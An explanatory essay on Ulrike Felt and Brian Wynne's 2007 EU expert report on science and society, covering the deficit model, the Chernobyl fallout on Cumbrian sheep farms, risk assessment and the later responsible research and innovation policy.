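# Ulrike Felt and the 2007 report "Taking European Knowledge Society Seriously"

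## Where the report came from and why it rejected the deficit model

Ulrike Felt is an Austrian scholar of science and technology studies (STS), the field that studies how science, technology and society shape one another. From 2005 to 2007 she was rapporteur, the member responsible for the text, of an expert group that advised the European Commission on public unease with science. Brian Wynne, a British STS scholar at Lancaster University, chaired the group. Its report, *Taking European Knowledge Society Seriously* (Felt, Wynne and colleagues, 2007), argued that European institutions had misunderstood their publics. According to the report, people who objected to a technology such as genetically modified (GM) crops were reacting largely to how governments, companies and scientific advisers had steered and defended it, and lessons in genetics would not have won them over.

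Wynne chaired the group and Felt was its rapporteur, though some later accounts reverse the roles. Felt trained as a physicist, took a doctorate in Vienna in 1983 and then spent five years on a team studying the history of CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. She became professor of social studies of science at the University of Vienna in 1999. Wynne had criticised official explanations of public mistrust for years, and had done the fieldwork behind one of the group's most detailed case studies.

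### What the Commission asked for

Two commitments in EU research policy were in tension. At Lisbon in 2000, the member states set a goal of becoming the world's leading knowledge-based economy by 2010, with research spending of 3% of GDP as a target. Political and industrial leaders worried that a public hostile to innovation would drive investment to the United States, China or India. But in 2001 the Commission had also promised to give citizens more say, in a white paper on governance and a Science and Society Action Plan. Public debate that can change the outcome takes time, but the Lisbon agenda prioritised speed.

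The dispute over GM crops, which began in the mid-1990s and was still unresolved when the group reported, made the conflict hard to ignore. Levidow (2007), in *Contesting Lay/Expert Boundaries*, describes how activists connected the crops with globalisation, industrial farming and the recent BSE (mad cow disease) scandal. Governments wavered. French regulators had led the EU's authorisation of one GM maize, but in February 1997 the French prime minister refused to let farmers grow it.

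The Commission's research directorate therefore asked the group to analyse a "growing uneasiness" between science and society and to suggest better ways of connecting expertise with public concerns. The directorate was looking ahead to the Seventh Framework Programme, the EU's next large research budget. The terms of reference, which Aarhus University's *Science and Governance* page summarises, already stated that civil society wanted more than communication. They described as insufficient the "deficit model", the assumption that people oppose a technology because they lack knowledge of the science. So the Commission's officials had begun to doubt the model before the group first met. The group added the less welcome suggestion that the behaviour of scientific and policy institutions was itself one of the causes of the uneasiness.

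The group first met in July 2005 and held five meetings of about two days each. Members wrote working papers, then longer "building blocks", which Felt and Wynne turned into a first full draft in the summer of 2006. Smaller teams then rewrote each chapter at least three times. In the preface, Wynne credits Felt with pulling the group back on track when his own "rather indulgent academic chairing" let discussion run on. The title page lists 14 authors, including Michel Callon, Sheila Jasanoff, Arie Rip and Andy Stirling, all prominent in STS, as well as lawyers and people from labour and public interest organisations. The philosopher Isabelle Stengers contributed but would not sign, and Wynne gives no reason in the preface. Nicole Dewandre, one of the officials who assisted the group, encouraged a broad treatment of the subject. René von Schomberg, later a leading figure in responsible research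 and innovation, replaced her in September 2006.

The Commission published the report in March 2007, with a notice that the views were the authors' own, and participants at a European conference discussed it that June. Wynne wrote that not all the authors endorsed every word. He also apologised, "but only up to a point", for the difficulty of the prose, and said he personally preferred slow influence to quick recognition that hid the hard questions.

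The group's terms of reference required it to build on existing research and on the experience of policymakers and civil society, and it gathered no new data. Much of the research it reviewed consists of case studies, and its members had written a good deal of that research themselves.

### The deficit model and its critics

The history usually starts with the Royal Society's *The Public Understanding of Science*, which a committee under the geneticist Walter Bodmer wrote in 1985. Miller, Bauer and colleagues recall in a later retrospective, also titled *The Public Understanding of Science*, that British scientists felt under attack in the Thatcher years. Bodmer's committee held that hostility or indifference to science weakened industry, and that citizens needed to know some science to judge disputes over nuclear power or acid rain. It told scientists that they had a duty to communicate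 with the public. A large effort to popularise science followed.

Felt and colleagues read the 1985 document as a statement by senior scientists that public criticism was irrational and threatened progress. Their reading is harsher than the text supports. Bodmer's committee wrote that wider understanding would "not automatically lead to a consensus", only to better informed decisions, and after reviewing current surveys it called the public "guardedly supportive of science while being wary of some of its applications". The criticism fits the committee's discussion of risk better. The committee noticed that some people demanded absolute safety from drugs and nuclear plants while accepting much lower standards on the roads. It mentioned beliefs about the power of large organisations as one possible reason, but blamed much of the inconsistency on poor understanding of risk and statistics.

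In the late 1980s, researchers began interviewing people caught up in disputes over radioactive fallout, medical treatments and local pollution. They found plenty of ignorance, but they also found that people paid close attention to the conduct of the bodies in charge, which they depended on and often had grounds to distrust. Wynne (2006), in *Public Engagement as a Means of Restoring Public Trust in Science*, writes that critics of the deficit model had always assumed that the public lacks scientific knowledge, as scientists do outside their own fields, but denied that this lack explains opposition to nuclear power or pesticides.

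### Sheep, soil and caesium in the Lake District

The group's example of how such distrust arises comes from hill farms in Cumbria, in northwest England. After the explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear plant on 26 April 1986, thunderstorms in early May washed radioactive caesium onto the British uplands. Government scientists said there would be no problem. They believed that sheep would take in caesium once, from the surface of the grass, and that rain would then carry the rest into the soil, which would bind it.

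On 13 May the agriculture ministry measured 1,500 becquerels per kilogram in lamb from the Cumbrian fells, above the limit of 1,000. On 20 June it banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in the affected areas for three weeks. Nisbet (2026), in *The co-expertise experience of upland sheep farmers in the UK*, explains the reasoning that a lamb excretes about half of its caesium every 12 days, so an animal at 1,500 would drop to roughly 450 in three weeks if it ate no more caesium.

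But the lambs did eat more caesium. The belief that soil would hold it came from studies of lowland clay, whose minerals bind caesium. It stays mobile in the acidic, peaty soils of the uplands, so the grass takes it up and the sheep eat it again, year after year. On 24 July the government made the ban indefinite. The restrictions covered about 9,000 farms and more than four million sheep across the United Kingdom. According to The Independent, 334 farms in North Wales and eight in Cumbria were still under restriction 26 years after the accident. The last controls ended on 1 June 2012.

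Scientists could have known that caesium behaves differently in such peaty soils. Felt and colleagues report that researchers had described this in the 1960s, and that Britain's Agricultural Research Council had printed the findings in its annual reports. The research then lapsed, though nobody had suppressed the findings, and by 1986 the official experts denied that anyone had known. The group calls this "unlearning", and uses it to question the picture of science as a store of knowledge that only grows. It also points out that the scientists had treated their assumption about the soil as a fact rather than as something to test, and discovered that it was an assumption when the sheep proved it wrong.

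The farmers had to deal with both the mistake and advice they could see was impractical. Officials told them to hold their lambs until the levels fell, but hill farms have little good pasture, lambs kept too long lose condition and price, and the spring lambs bring in the farm's only significant income of the year. A farmer who wanted to sell had to give five days' notice and wait for a monitoring team. Wynne and his colleagues interviewed Cumbrian farmers in the late 1980s and found that the confident tone of official statements had itself done damage, because farmers were used to unpredictable weather and markets and did not believe in that kind of certainty. Some suspected that the caesium came from the nearby Sellafield nuclear site, where a reactor had caught fire in 1957. Earlier measurements covered only the coast, so there was no upland record to settle the question.

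Trust could recover where scientists behaved differently. Nisbet describes researchers from a local institute who stayed on the farms, were open about what they did not know, and earned a good reputation, even though the farmers still distrusted central government. In *The science of the lambs*, the sociologists Harry Collins and Trevor Pinch quote a farmers' union representative: "When a scientist says he doesn't know, perhaps there's hope for the future!"

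The scientific error is beyond dispute, and the Macaulay Institute's *Radiocaesium* page, written by soil specialists, confirms it. The evidence for why trust collapsed is thinner and comes mainly from Wynne's interviews, on which Nisbet also draws. The effect of the caesium affair is also hard to isolate because the same ministry was soon struggling with BSE and salmonella. In the officials' defence, a minister's answer in Hansard (1991) put compensation to farmers at over £8 million and listed protecting consumers as the first priority. Officials seem to have achieved this, since inspectors checked more than 11,000 carcasses in 1989 and found none above the limit. Sheep farmers also know far more about sheep than most shoppers know about GM soya, so the case cannot show that lay people in general hold expertise that officials lack. But it does refute the idea that distrust of official science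 must come from ignorance of it, because the textbook belief was wrong here and teaching it to the farmers would have made matters worse.

### Selective unease and the return of the deficit

The group concluded from research of this kind that the European public had no general fear of science. People relied on most of it without thinking and welcomed much that was new, but they were disaffected with particular fields and the institutions behind them. Newer figures are consistent with this. In 2026, the Royal Society returned to Bodmer's subject after 40 years and cited a 2025 British survey in which 87% of people trusted university scientists, while fewer trusted scientists in industry and government. If ignorance of science drove distrust, a scientist's employer should matter much less.

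By 2007 few officials defended the deficit model openly. A House of Lords committee had criticised it in 2000 and recommended dialogue, and public engagement became fashionable. Wynne complained that the model kept coming back in new forms. Once experts could no longer respectably say that the public did not know the facts, they said that it did not understand how science works and wanted zero risk, or that it failed to appreciate the benefits. He considered the supposed demand for zero risk "largely evidence-free". He argued that people in open-ended interviews usually expect surprises and want to know who will deal with them, a point that leads into the group's critique of risk assessment. *Does “distance lend enchantment”?*, a 2025 study of American attitudes to deepfakes, found a similar habit among lay people. Members of one focus group blamed other people's unwillingness to learn how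 the algorithms work.

Engagement exercises can also bring back the deficit model. The group's example was "GM Nation?", a debate the British government sponsored in the summer of 2003. An advisory commission had proposed it to let the public discuss questions beyond the effects of herbicides on wildlife. Levidow reports that several hundred open meetings drew over 20,000 people. Meanwhile, an expert panel reviewed the science and a government department reviewed costs and benefits. Most participants in the meetings were sceptical or hostile, and an industry coalition replied that activists had hijacked the meetings.

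The organisers had also arranged separate focus groups and screened out people already active on the issue. They gave participants opposing views to read without saying who held them, although people often judge a claim by its source. Levidow, a critic of the government's approach, thinks this shows a preference for citizens without opinions, whom experts can then inform. The objection about representativeness is still fair, since people who give up an evening to discuss GM crops are not a cross-section of the country.

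Felt and colleagues instead complained, citing earlier work by James Wilsdon and Rebecca Willis, that participants could not tell what the debate was for and that nobody believed the outcome was open. Everyone assumed that the government favoured the crops. The chair of the debate advised ministers to say so and give their reasons, so that people could argue with a stated position, but the ministers ignored this advice. The claim that nobody believed the outcome was open is surely an overstatement, but the government had promised only to take public opinion into account "as far as possible".

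### Three models, and who does the inviting

To classify such exercises, the group described three models of how science and the public relate, adapted from earlier work by Callon (2001) and Felt (2002). In the public education model, which is the deficit model in institutional form, science stands apart from society, mistrust comes from illiteracy or superstition, and scientists instruct the public. In the model of public dialogue and participation, citizens, industry and authorities debate science with scientists, and this debate gives decisions their legitimacy, but scientists alone still produce the knowledge. In the co-production model, concerned groups take part in the research itself, and laboratories remain central but work on different questions. The group cited American AIDS activists who became experts and French patients' associations that help direct research on their diseases.

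"GM Nation?" belongs to the dialogue model, and its troubles show why the group also distinguished invited from uninvited participation. In invited participation, an agency, company or research funder chooses the topic, the timing and the people. The people concerned start uninvited participation themselves, as in the protests against nuclear power from the 1970s, patients' movements and seed exchanges among farmers. Organisers of invited exercises can leave out the question that people most want to raise, such as whether a technology is needed at all, and can choose citizens with no settled view over those who have spent years on the subject. The group still saw value in invited exercises. It praised the Danish board of technology, whose findings reach parliament, and asked organisers to stop treating consensus as the goal, because a clear record of where people disagree may be more useful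 to a government.

### How far knowledge predicts attitudes

Case studies can show that ignorance does not explain a particular quarrel, but not how much knowledge matters across a whole population. On that question, surveys have supported the deficit model more than its critics might expect. In the 2018 Wellcome Global Monitor, people who knew more science tended to view it more favourably in all but one of 144 countries. Pooled results from 193 earlier surveys in 40 countries also show a small positive correlation between knowledge of science and favourable attitudes towards it.

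*Learning to support science*, which uses American survey data from 2018, reports only a small relationship between scientific literacy and support for science. The review of research in *Beyond deficit and coexistence* (2026) still treats knowledge as a real predictor, modest but consistent across countries, but adds that the link often weakens or even reverses on contentious issues. Governments most want the link to hold on those issues. According to *Belief in science-related conspiracy theories is not just a matter of knowledge* (2025), the democratic quality of a country also helps protect its citizens against believing conspiracy theories about science.

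Better support for education comes from studies of teaching, which measure what happens when people learn something. Chen (2026) pooled research on climate lessons and found large effects on knowledge, which rose by about 1.1 standard deviations, and on attitudes, which shifted by about 0.9. The attitude figure rests on 11 results that varied widely. Chen had only three results for action and found no significant effect. Coming to care about climate change also differs from approving of a product that a company wants to sell.

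Felt and colleagues wrote that mistrust did not come "solely or primarily" from misunderstanding. This evidence clearly supports the claim that misunderstanding was not the only cause. The claim that it was not the main cause is well supported for disputes like those over GM crops and Cumbrian lamb, but less certain for attitudes to science in general, where knowledge makes a small but consistent difference in surveys.

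## From assessing risk to debating the purposes of innovation

Felt and Wynne's group argued that regulators asked only whether a product was safe, while many people also wanted to know what it was for, who would gain from it and who would take charge if something went wrong. The group traced this narrow focus to a division of labour that American advisers had set out in 1983.

### The Red Book and where values enter

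In the early 1980s, American agencies faced bitter disputes over saccharin, asbestos and formaldehyde, and critics often attacked the science behind the agencies' decisions. Congress asked whether it would help to separate the people who estimated dangers from the officials who decided what to do about them. The National Research Council answered in *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983), widely known as the Red Book. Its committee defined risk assessment as the use of facts to establish how a hazard affects health, and risk management as the choice of a response, which also depends on costs, engineering and politics. In a full assessment, scientists find out whether a substance causes harm, how the harm varies with the dose and how much of the substance people are exposed to, then combine the answers into an estimate of the risk.

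Felt and colleagues describe this as a "categorical separation", in which scientists first discover the facts, and values are considered only afterwards. They found the same pattern in EU rules on nuclear safety, chemicals, medicines, food and biotechnology. But their account oversimplifies the American original. In its closing chapter, *Recommendations*, the committee wrote that assessment "cannot be made completely free of policy considerations", and it warned against treating assessment as strictly scientific. It also advised against moving assessors into a separate organisation, because they need to talk with decision-makers.

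In the cancer tests the committee discussed, for example, toxicologists give animals high doses because low doses would cause too few tumours to detect. The largest such study used 24,000 animals and was designed only to find the dose that raised tumour rates by 1%, but regulators often worry about risks between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000. Someone therefore has to extend the curve relating dose to tumour rate down to lower doses. *The Nature of Risk Assessment*, the book's first chapter, presents five curves for the same mouse experiment that diverge at low doses, including one with a threshold below which the substance does no harm. The data cannot show which curve is right, so an agency that picks a cautious one is partly making policy. The committee called such choices "risk assessment policy" and wanted agencies to set them out in guidelines.

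Felt and colleagues mentioned this concession but thought it covered too little. The committee had accepted that values play a part where the data run out, but the group argued that they enter earlier, when somebody decides what to assess. An assessor can measure damage to health by deaths, illness or quality of life, and can average over a whole population or look separately at children and workers. The group's example was Shell's plan to sink the Brent Spar, a disused North Sea oil installation, in the Atlantic. Shell could assess the effects of sinking one installation, but its opponents were also considering the 400 or more that might follow, along with other wastes whose dumping campaigners had managed to suspend, so the two sides could have agreed on every measurement and still reached different conclusions.

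American practice later gave this stage a larger role. A 2009 follow-up from National Academies Press describes a planning step in which managers consult assessors and other interested parties on an assessment's goals, options and scope before it begins.

The group's clearest example is a nuclear power station that causes one accidental death a year for every million people exposed. If two million people are exposed, the expected toll is two deaths a year, or 80 over 40 years. A government that approves the station because it finds this number acceptably small treats human deaths as the only harm that matters. It ignores radioactive waste and plutonium production, and it does not ask whether the country could produce the same electricity another way.

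These are choices about what to value, and a more accurate accident estimate would not remove them. The argument applies only to a government that relies on the number alone, since an analyst can report a death rate and still believe that other things matter. The omissions do not all favour the station, because a comparison with coal, whose smoke also kills people, might make nuclear power look better. The example is also slightly awkward for the group, which notes elsewhere that rules on ionising radiation, unusually, already required a justification in terms of benefits.

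### Five conditions of knowledge

Even after assessors have decided what to count, they may lack the knowledge needed for a calculation. Officials tended to call all such gaps "uncertainty", but the group distinguished five conditions, which the table applies to a nuclear power station.

| Condition | What assessors know | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | The possible harms and their probabilities | Engineers know from long operating records how often a common type of pump fails |
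| Uncertainty | The possible harms, but not their probabilities | A new reactor design could melt down, but no reactor of that design has run long enough to show how often |
| Ambiguity | Perhaps the probabilities, but not an agreed meaning of harm | People disagree over how to weigh deaths, abandoned farmland and the burden of waste on later generations |
| Ignorance | Only some of the possible harms | Before the Chernobyl fallout, British officials did not think to ask whether caesium would behave differently in peaty soil |
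| Indeterminacy | Things that depend partly on what society has already chosen or expects to choose | A country committed to reactors pays for decades of reactor research, learns less about the alternatives, and then prefers reactors because it understands them better |

Probability calculations belong to the condition of risk, where an assessor can multiply each harm by its probability, add up the results and compare the total with that of another option. The group considered this method "strictly not applicable" under uncertainty. Many statisticians would disagree, because they treat a probability as a degree of belief and would assign one even to a reactor that nobody has built. Their approach helps much less with ambiguity, since a government cannot use probabilities to decide how to compare a death with an abandoned valley. It also cannot cover a particular harm that nobody has thought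 of. The group added that several of these conditions usually occur together, and that they are different problems rather than degrees of one problem.

This analysis underlies the group's criticism of the Commission's 2000 statement on the precautionary principle, the idea that governments may act before harm is scientifically certain. The Commission treated precaution as a way to manage risks that scientists could not fully evaluate. It accepted that assessors make cautious assumptions, such as safety factors for chemicals in food, but did not count these as applying the principle. The group argued that precaution should also affect how scientists assess a product, including which alternatives they examine and how hard they look for blind spots. In the group's view, precaution comes from taking the limits of science seriously, and American officials were wrong to present it as hostility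 to science.

### From risk governance to innovation governance

The group's case study of xenotransplantation, the use of animal organs in human patients, shows what can happen when a debate is limited to risk. Doctors hoped that pig organs would relieve the shortage of human ones, but an unknown infection might pass from the pig to the patient and then to the public. In 1999, the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, called for a binding moratorium on clinical trials. In 2001, the United States issued a guideline allowing trials, and a Council of Europe working party then changed its position. A new recommendation in 2003 allowed trials under strict rules for patients and their relatives. A scientific committee of the European Commission had already accepted that patients, and perhaps other people, might have to waive some of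 their human rights so that doctors could keep them under surveillance.

By then the debate had become a choice between public safety and the freedom of patients. The group objected that the moratorium had been dropped from the options without explanation. There may have been good reasons to proceed, since people die waiting for organs, but someone should have had to state them.

The group used the term "innovation governance" for an approach that keeps the question of safety and adds questions about an innovation's purpose, its likely benefits, who would receive them, who would own the knowledge and what else might meet the same need. European regulators had added ethics committees to their procedures, but the group thought these had turned ethics into another specialism for experts. In a talk published in 2009, Felt described the shift to innovation governance as looking at the whole innovation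 process instead of only at risks that might emerge at its end.

For the same reason, the group attacked the EU's target of spending 3% of GDP on research. It called the figure "an irrelevant and misleading indicator" because it left open what Europe would do with the money. "Irrelevant" is too strong, since a government that wants to change the direction of research still needs a research budget. But the target does imply that more innovation is always better, and the group wanted governments to ask which innovations they were paying for.

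### Two ways of organising innovation

The group described two regimes of innovation, or sets of rules and habits that determine how people think new technology should come about. It invented the names for both but drew on existing research in economics and sociology.

In the regime of technoscientific promises, scientists and companies attract money by claiming that an emerging technology will solve health or environmental problems. Biotechnology in the 1980s and nanotechnology in the 2000s were the main examples. Promoters present progress as almost inevitable, sometimes by citing a "law" such as Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles about every two years. They claim patents early, warn that latecomers will get nothing, and leave the public to wait for the product and then buy it.

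Felt and colleagues accepted that new technologies need some promises. A promising idea may die if investors demand quick returns, and people have to believe in it before anyone can show that it works. But exaggerated promises lead to disappointment. Ministers who have championed a technology are badly placed to judge it, and debate soon splits into camps for and against. The group also noticed that promoters tell investors and patent offices that the technology is revolutionary, but tell worried citizens that it is nothing unusual, since farmers have always altered the genes of their crops.

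The alternative was collective experimentation, in which the people who have a problem help set the goals and learn from trials. Open-source software was the leading example. Its General Public Licence lets anyone use, change and redistribute a program free of charge, and stops companies from turning the shared code into private property. Other examples included patients' associations, French farmers who breed plants with researchers and exchange what they learn, and mountain bikers and kitesurfers who had improved their own equipment.

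The group was frank about the weaknesses of this regime as well:

- It is laborious, loosely coordinated and slow, though the group thought slowness partly a virtue and suggested a "slow innovation" programme modelled on slow food.
- Many people wait for others to do the work and then use the results, as happens with open-source software.
- Drug companies can turn patients' associations into testing grounds for their products.
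- Nobody may collect the lessons of scattered trials or carry them into the next one. Researchers who studied social experiments with electric vehicles found missed opportunities to learn.

The group wanted to combine the two regimes, with promises that "help, not lead". In a milder 2009 talk, Felt asked how the two might coexist fruitfully. The group admitted to "some asymmetry" in how it presented them, which it justified by its belief that a European knowledge society must in the long run rest on collective experimentation. It judged the promise regime largely by its disappointments and illustrated collective experimentation mainly with cases it admired.

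The report also had little evidence that collective experimentation could work on a large scale. It proposed that farmers, shops, consumers and others jointly draw up a research agenda for local, low-input food, but it had no results to support the idea. Workers in British defence companies had drawn up alternative research plans in the 1970s and 1980s, but nobody tried them. The two regimes may also depend on each other more than the group acknowledged. Open-source programmers rely on cheap, powerful chips, which the semiconductor industry produced by treating Moore's law as a target.

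### Society as laboratory

Collective experimentation appealed to the group partly because it believed that society was already an experiment. It took this idea from the German sociologists Wolfgang Krohn and Johannes Weyer, who had written in the late 1980s that society had become the laboratory. Companies test products before selling them, but no test can reproduce all the conditions of use, even for a hammer or a paper clip. For a commercial GM crop, those conditions include neighbouring plants, insects, weather, farmers' behaviour and the systems that separate GM grain from other grain. Some important effects will therefore become apparent only after the crop is released.

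The group acknowledged that this has always been true, but argued that the problem had grown because technologies had become more complex and commercial pressure had shortened the time between laboratory and market. If so, citizens are taking part in experiments that nobody has described to them as such. The group asked who should help design these experiments, who should interpret the results and who should have a veto.

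The report did not answer the question about the veto, the hardest of the three. A patient can refuse to join a drug trial, but one person cannot opt out of a crop that changes the countryside, and if everyone had a veto, a single objector could block any such crop. Keeping an older technology also exposes people to its dangers, often without their consent. The group's minimum demand, that institutions admit the predicament, is easier to defend. An honest regulator would treat approval as the start of monitoring and say in advance which findings would reopen the decision. If a technology is released without records or a plan for learning from it, people face the hazards of an experiment and society learns very little.

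### A race with no time to lose

According to the group, governments found it hard to ask such questions because they believed they were in a race. It called this belief a master narrative, a widely shared story that determines which policies seem possible. In a 2006 report to the Commission, a group led by Esko Aho, a former prime minister of Finland, warned that Europeans' way of life was under threat and that leaders must act "before it is too late". Three years earlier, the Commission had said in a press release that the United States understood the value of research and that Europe was lagging behind. Yet a 2002 American report on emerging technologies used much the same language: "we must move forward if we are not to fall behind".

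In this story, the main danger is missing an opportunity, and harm from the technology is a minor concern. Law, ethics and public debate then seem to slow innovation down, and people who ask where the race is going seem to be helping competitors.

The group thought such stories could outlast the evidence for them, and cited work by Melissa Leach and James Fairhead on West Africa. Western experts saw a landscape of forest patches and savannah and concluded that local farmers had destroyed a larger forest. Leach and Fairhead found no sound historical basis for this account, but development agencies kept using versions of it to justify controls on how people farmed.

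The West African case shows that experts can hold on to a false story, but not that the story about competition is false. Felt and colleagues wrote that master narratives can be partly true, and they did not deny that innovation contributes to growth. If a rival is about to capture an industry, a long debate does some harm, and the group never estimated how much. Its better point was that urgency gives a government no reason to choose one technology over another and makes it less likely to compare the alternatives.

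### What upstream deliberation would involve

The group's remedy was upstream deliberation, which means public debate about the purposes and direction of research before governments and companies make commitments that are hard to reverse. The group asked European institutions to build their capacity to debate and settle questions about the direction, scale and speed of innovation, and to find structured ways to appraise the benefits that promoters claim. It did not propose that the public vote on research projects or take over the work of scientists.

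The group also warned that a single event, however early, is not enough, because the issues change as a technology develops and people need to return to them. Organisers should fit the form of participation to each case rather than rely on a standard kit of good practice, and they should not force a consensus. The group thought it "foolish to romanticise" the public, since most citizens are not "straining at the leash" to become amateur scientists and many are indifferent or fatalistic. Felt made a similar point in answering questions after her 2009 talk. She said that not all citizens or scientists are interested in such discussions, so institutions should make open offers without imposing engagement. She estimated that more than 90% of research never attracts public attention.

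The remaining warning concerned the organisers' motives. An exercise that can only end in approval is really meant to sell the technology. Officials tended to welcome upstream participation "so long as it complies with the innovators' demands", and the group's example was a 2005 speech by Janez Potočnik, the EU research commissioner. He accepted that public resistance did not simply come from ignorance, but he seemed to assume that citizens could contribute to the study of risks and had nothing to add about the direction of research.

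Early debate is difficult because people know least about a technology when it is easiest to change. The group recognised a related problem in research policy. Governments cannot pursue every option forever, but it is hard to say when they should start dropping some. Repeated deliberation helps because later discussions can correct earlier ones, but only if someone is still pursuing an alternative.

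### Who decides, and whether all framings are equal

The group made a convincing case that values shape risk assessments, but this does not show that citizens' panels or concerned groups should choose those values. Elected ministers, parliaments, or regulators who act under a law and explain their assumptions could also choose them. The Red Book committee preferred to leave the choice to regulators and to open written assessments to public inspection.

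One of the group's more modest proposals would work under any of these arrangements. Scientific advisers would give policymakers a few alternative interpretations, with the assumptions behind each, instead of a single recommendation. Ministers could then see which parts of the advice depended on values and take responsibility for them. The proposal would improve decisions even in a country that held no public deliberation, so it does not support the larger claim that deliberation is necessary.

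Every assessment has a framing, but some framings are better than others. An assessment that ignores a known cause of death is worse than one that includes it, whatever the assessor's values. Evidence can also rule out some answers even when it cannot show which of the remaining ones is right. The Red Book committee, for example, could reject one of its five cancer curves because nobody could think of a biological mechanism that would produce it.

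Felt and colleagues anticipated the charge that they had reduced science to opinion. They wrote that issues such as sustainability and risk are "profoundly structured and constrained by natural realities", and that people shape these issues only within those limits, by deciding where to draw the boundaries and what to include. In a footnote they rejected as a "persistent fallacy" the idea that social construction means scientific knowledge merely reflects what some interest group wants to believe. Their best example, the caesium contamination in Cumbria, supports them, because the caesium stayed in the grass whatever officials assumed about the soil.

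This answers the accusation of relativism, but the group added that such issues remain open to "a variety of equally legitimate and authoritative interpretations". Natural limits can rule out a false belief about soil, but they don't determine whether a government should give more weight to cheap electricity now or to the people who will have to guard the waste. The group gave no rule for choosing between positions that are both consistent with the facts. It left that choice to deliberation, without saying who should decide if deliberation ends in disagreement.

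## What EU policy took up and what scholars disputed

At the end of their 17 recommendations, Felt and colleagues wrote that they did not expect policymakers to welcome even a majority of them, because the proposals required cultural change and carried institutional risk. They were about right, since the Commission later used much of the language of public participation but mostly did not act on the recommendations that would have changed how it regulates products or takes advice. Scholars who also wanted more democratic science policy found faults in the report's reasoning.

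### Early readers and a second expert group

After the European conference of June 2007, Mariachiara Tallacchini, a lawyer and one of the report's 14 authors, translated the report into Italian. The Bassetti Foundation, which promotes debate about innovation, held a seminar on it in Milan on 15 February 2008. In its notice, the foundation linked the event to "responsible innovation", a phrase close to the one the Commission adopted a few years later.

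In an account published by the Bassetti Foundation, one participant recalls that Wynne again traced public questions to concerns about responsibility and benefit, and that some speakers had doubts. One said that the average level of scientific competence in Italy was low, and others feared that an honest debate about social ends would expose irreconcilable views of the common good. Wynne cited the courts and the 1970s public inquiry into nuclear reprocessing at Sellafield as models of a recognised procedure for hearing opposing sides. He added that such procedures could work only if the institutions acted in good faith. Many participants in "GM Nation?" had doubted the British government's good faith.

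Felt gave her own views in the talk published in 2009. That same year she was an ordinary member of another Commission expert group, MASIS (Monitoring Activities of Science in Society in Europe). Karen Siune chaired it and Eszter Markus was its rapporteur. Siune, Felt and Arie Rip had belonged to the 2007 group. Janez Potočnik, the commissioner whose 2005 speech the 2007 group had criticised, wrote the foreword to the MASIS report.

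*Challenging Futures of Science in Society* (Siune, Markus and colleagues, 2009) surveyed trends across Europe and suggested that a distinctively European model of science in society might be emerging. One sentence in its summary comes almost word for word from the 2007 report, which said that European institutions had the evidence to attribute "a more active and creative role to their publics". The 2009 version says that the institutions already "tend to" do this. The wording clearly shows the earlier report's influence, but it turns a criticism of the institutions into praise, and later figures on the projects the Commission funded give little support for that praise.

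### How responsible research and innovation emerged

Those figures come from researchers who traced the Commission's policy on public participation in science from 1998 to 2019. They read the official programmes, analysed descriptions of 65,908 projects funded between 1999 and June 2017, and interviewed nine former heads of unit and policy officers.

The interviews give mixed evidence about the 2007 report's influence. One former Commission official had disagreed with colleagues whose main question was how to make young people like science, and had drawn a good deal on what the official called "the report of Brian Wynne". Another said that the report "did not do a good job" of influencing policy officers. There is no sign that the Commission as an institution adopted the group's arguments.

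The financial crisis of 2008 changed the Commission's priorities, and its leaders wanted research to produce growth and jobs. In 2010 Robert-Jan Smits became the senior official in charge of research. According to one interviewee, he wanted to return research to universities and industry without the complication of civil society. The directorate for science and society disappeared, and the staff working on the subject fell from about 140 to 40. The Commission's first proposal for Horizon 2020, the research programme for 2014 to 2020, contained no successor to the Science in Society programme.

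The remaining officials needed a label that would connect their work to innovation. One of them recalled that they found "responsible research and innovation" (RRI) during a day of brainstorming. They promoted it to members of the European Parliament, whose amendments restored a dedicated programme. The Commission defined RRI as an approach in which researchers, citizens, companies and others work together throughout research so that the results fit society's values and needs. In practice it had six themes: public engagement, gender equality, science education, ethics, open access and governance. These matched the topics the officials had already been working on.

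The definition resembles the group's idea of innovation governance. René von Schomberg, who became the group's contact at the Commission in September 2006, later developed the concept of RRI and was writing about it by 2011. But this connection does not prove that one idea came from the other. Academic writers on responsible innovation cite the 2007 report, while the official's account of how the label arose concerns staff cuts and the need to save a programme. In 2013, some of the group's own members wrote only that its call for innovation governance "seems to resonate" with RRI.

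That remark appears in *Science in Society* (2013), a policy paper from the European Science Foundation (ESF), an association of research funders. Scholars cite the paper with Felt as first author, and her co-authors included Pierre-Benoît Joly, Rip and Andy Stirling, all from the 2007 group. The paper is the fullest statement of how Felt and her colleagues judged EU policy after the crisis.

They compared that policy to layers of rock. The Commission began in the late 1980s by informing citizens and surveying their attitudes. It later added awareness campaigns, then dialogue, then closer involvement of civil society, and finally RRI. Each new layer was added without replacing the older ones, so the old habit of explaining science to the public could return when money was short or politicians were in a hurry. They described RRI as still vague and warned of a "ritualisation trap", in which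 a project hands its thinking about society to one social scientist or adds a public event at the end.

The 2013 text discussed the working lives of scientists more than the 2007 report had. Universities judged researchers by publications and citations, which left them little time or reward for talking to people outside research, so official support for engagement changed little in laboratories. Felt returned to the problem in a 2017 chapter, whose title presents "response-able practices" and "new bureaucracies of virtue" as two possible results of RRI.

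### Participation in the research programmes

The project descriptions show how the meaning of participation changed. Among the 440 projects in the programmes on science and society, the share whose stated objectives mentioned public deliberation rose quickly after 2004 and peaked at almost 40% under the Seventh Framework Programme (2007–2013). The group's report cannot have started this rise, which began before the group published anything.

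Under Horizon 2020 the share fell below 12%. After 2016, more projects mentioned participation in producing research and innovation, including "citizen science", in which volunteers collect data or otherwise help researchers. One policy officer dismissed much of this as bird counting and feared that it would push aside discussion of what research was for. The word "innovation" appeared in 3% of the science and society projects in 2008 and in 64% by 2017.

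These programmes were a small part of EU research. The one under Horizon 2020 had €462 million, about 0.6% of the total budget. Of the roughly 65,500 projects outside them, at most 3.5% mentioned any form of public participation. That percentage is based on word counts in project summaries, where applicants tend to write what they think a funder wants to read, so it is better evidence of the Commission's priorities than of what researchers did. Some citizen science also gives volunteers a say in the research questions, which would bring it close to the group's idea of collective experimentation.

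Ryan (2015), in *Governance of EU research policy*, examined a selection of official texts from 2000 to 2012 and found an earlier retreat from the goal of direct participation. The texts increasingly described the citizen's role as scrutinising decisions from outside. Deliberation was still popular in project descriptions during some of those years, which suggests that the Commission was funding experiments in participation while its main policy documents offered citizens a smaller role.

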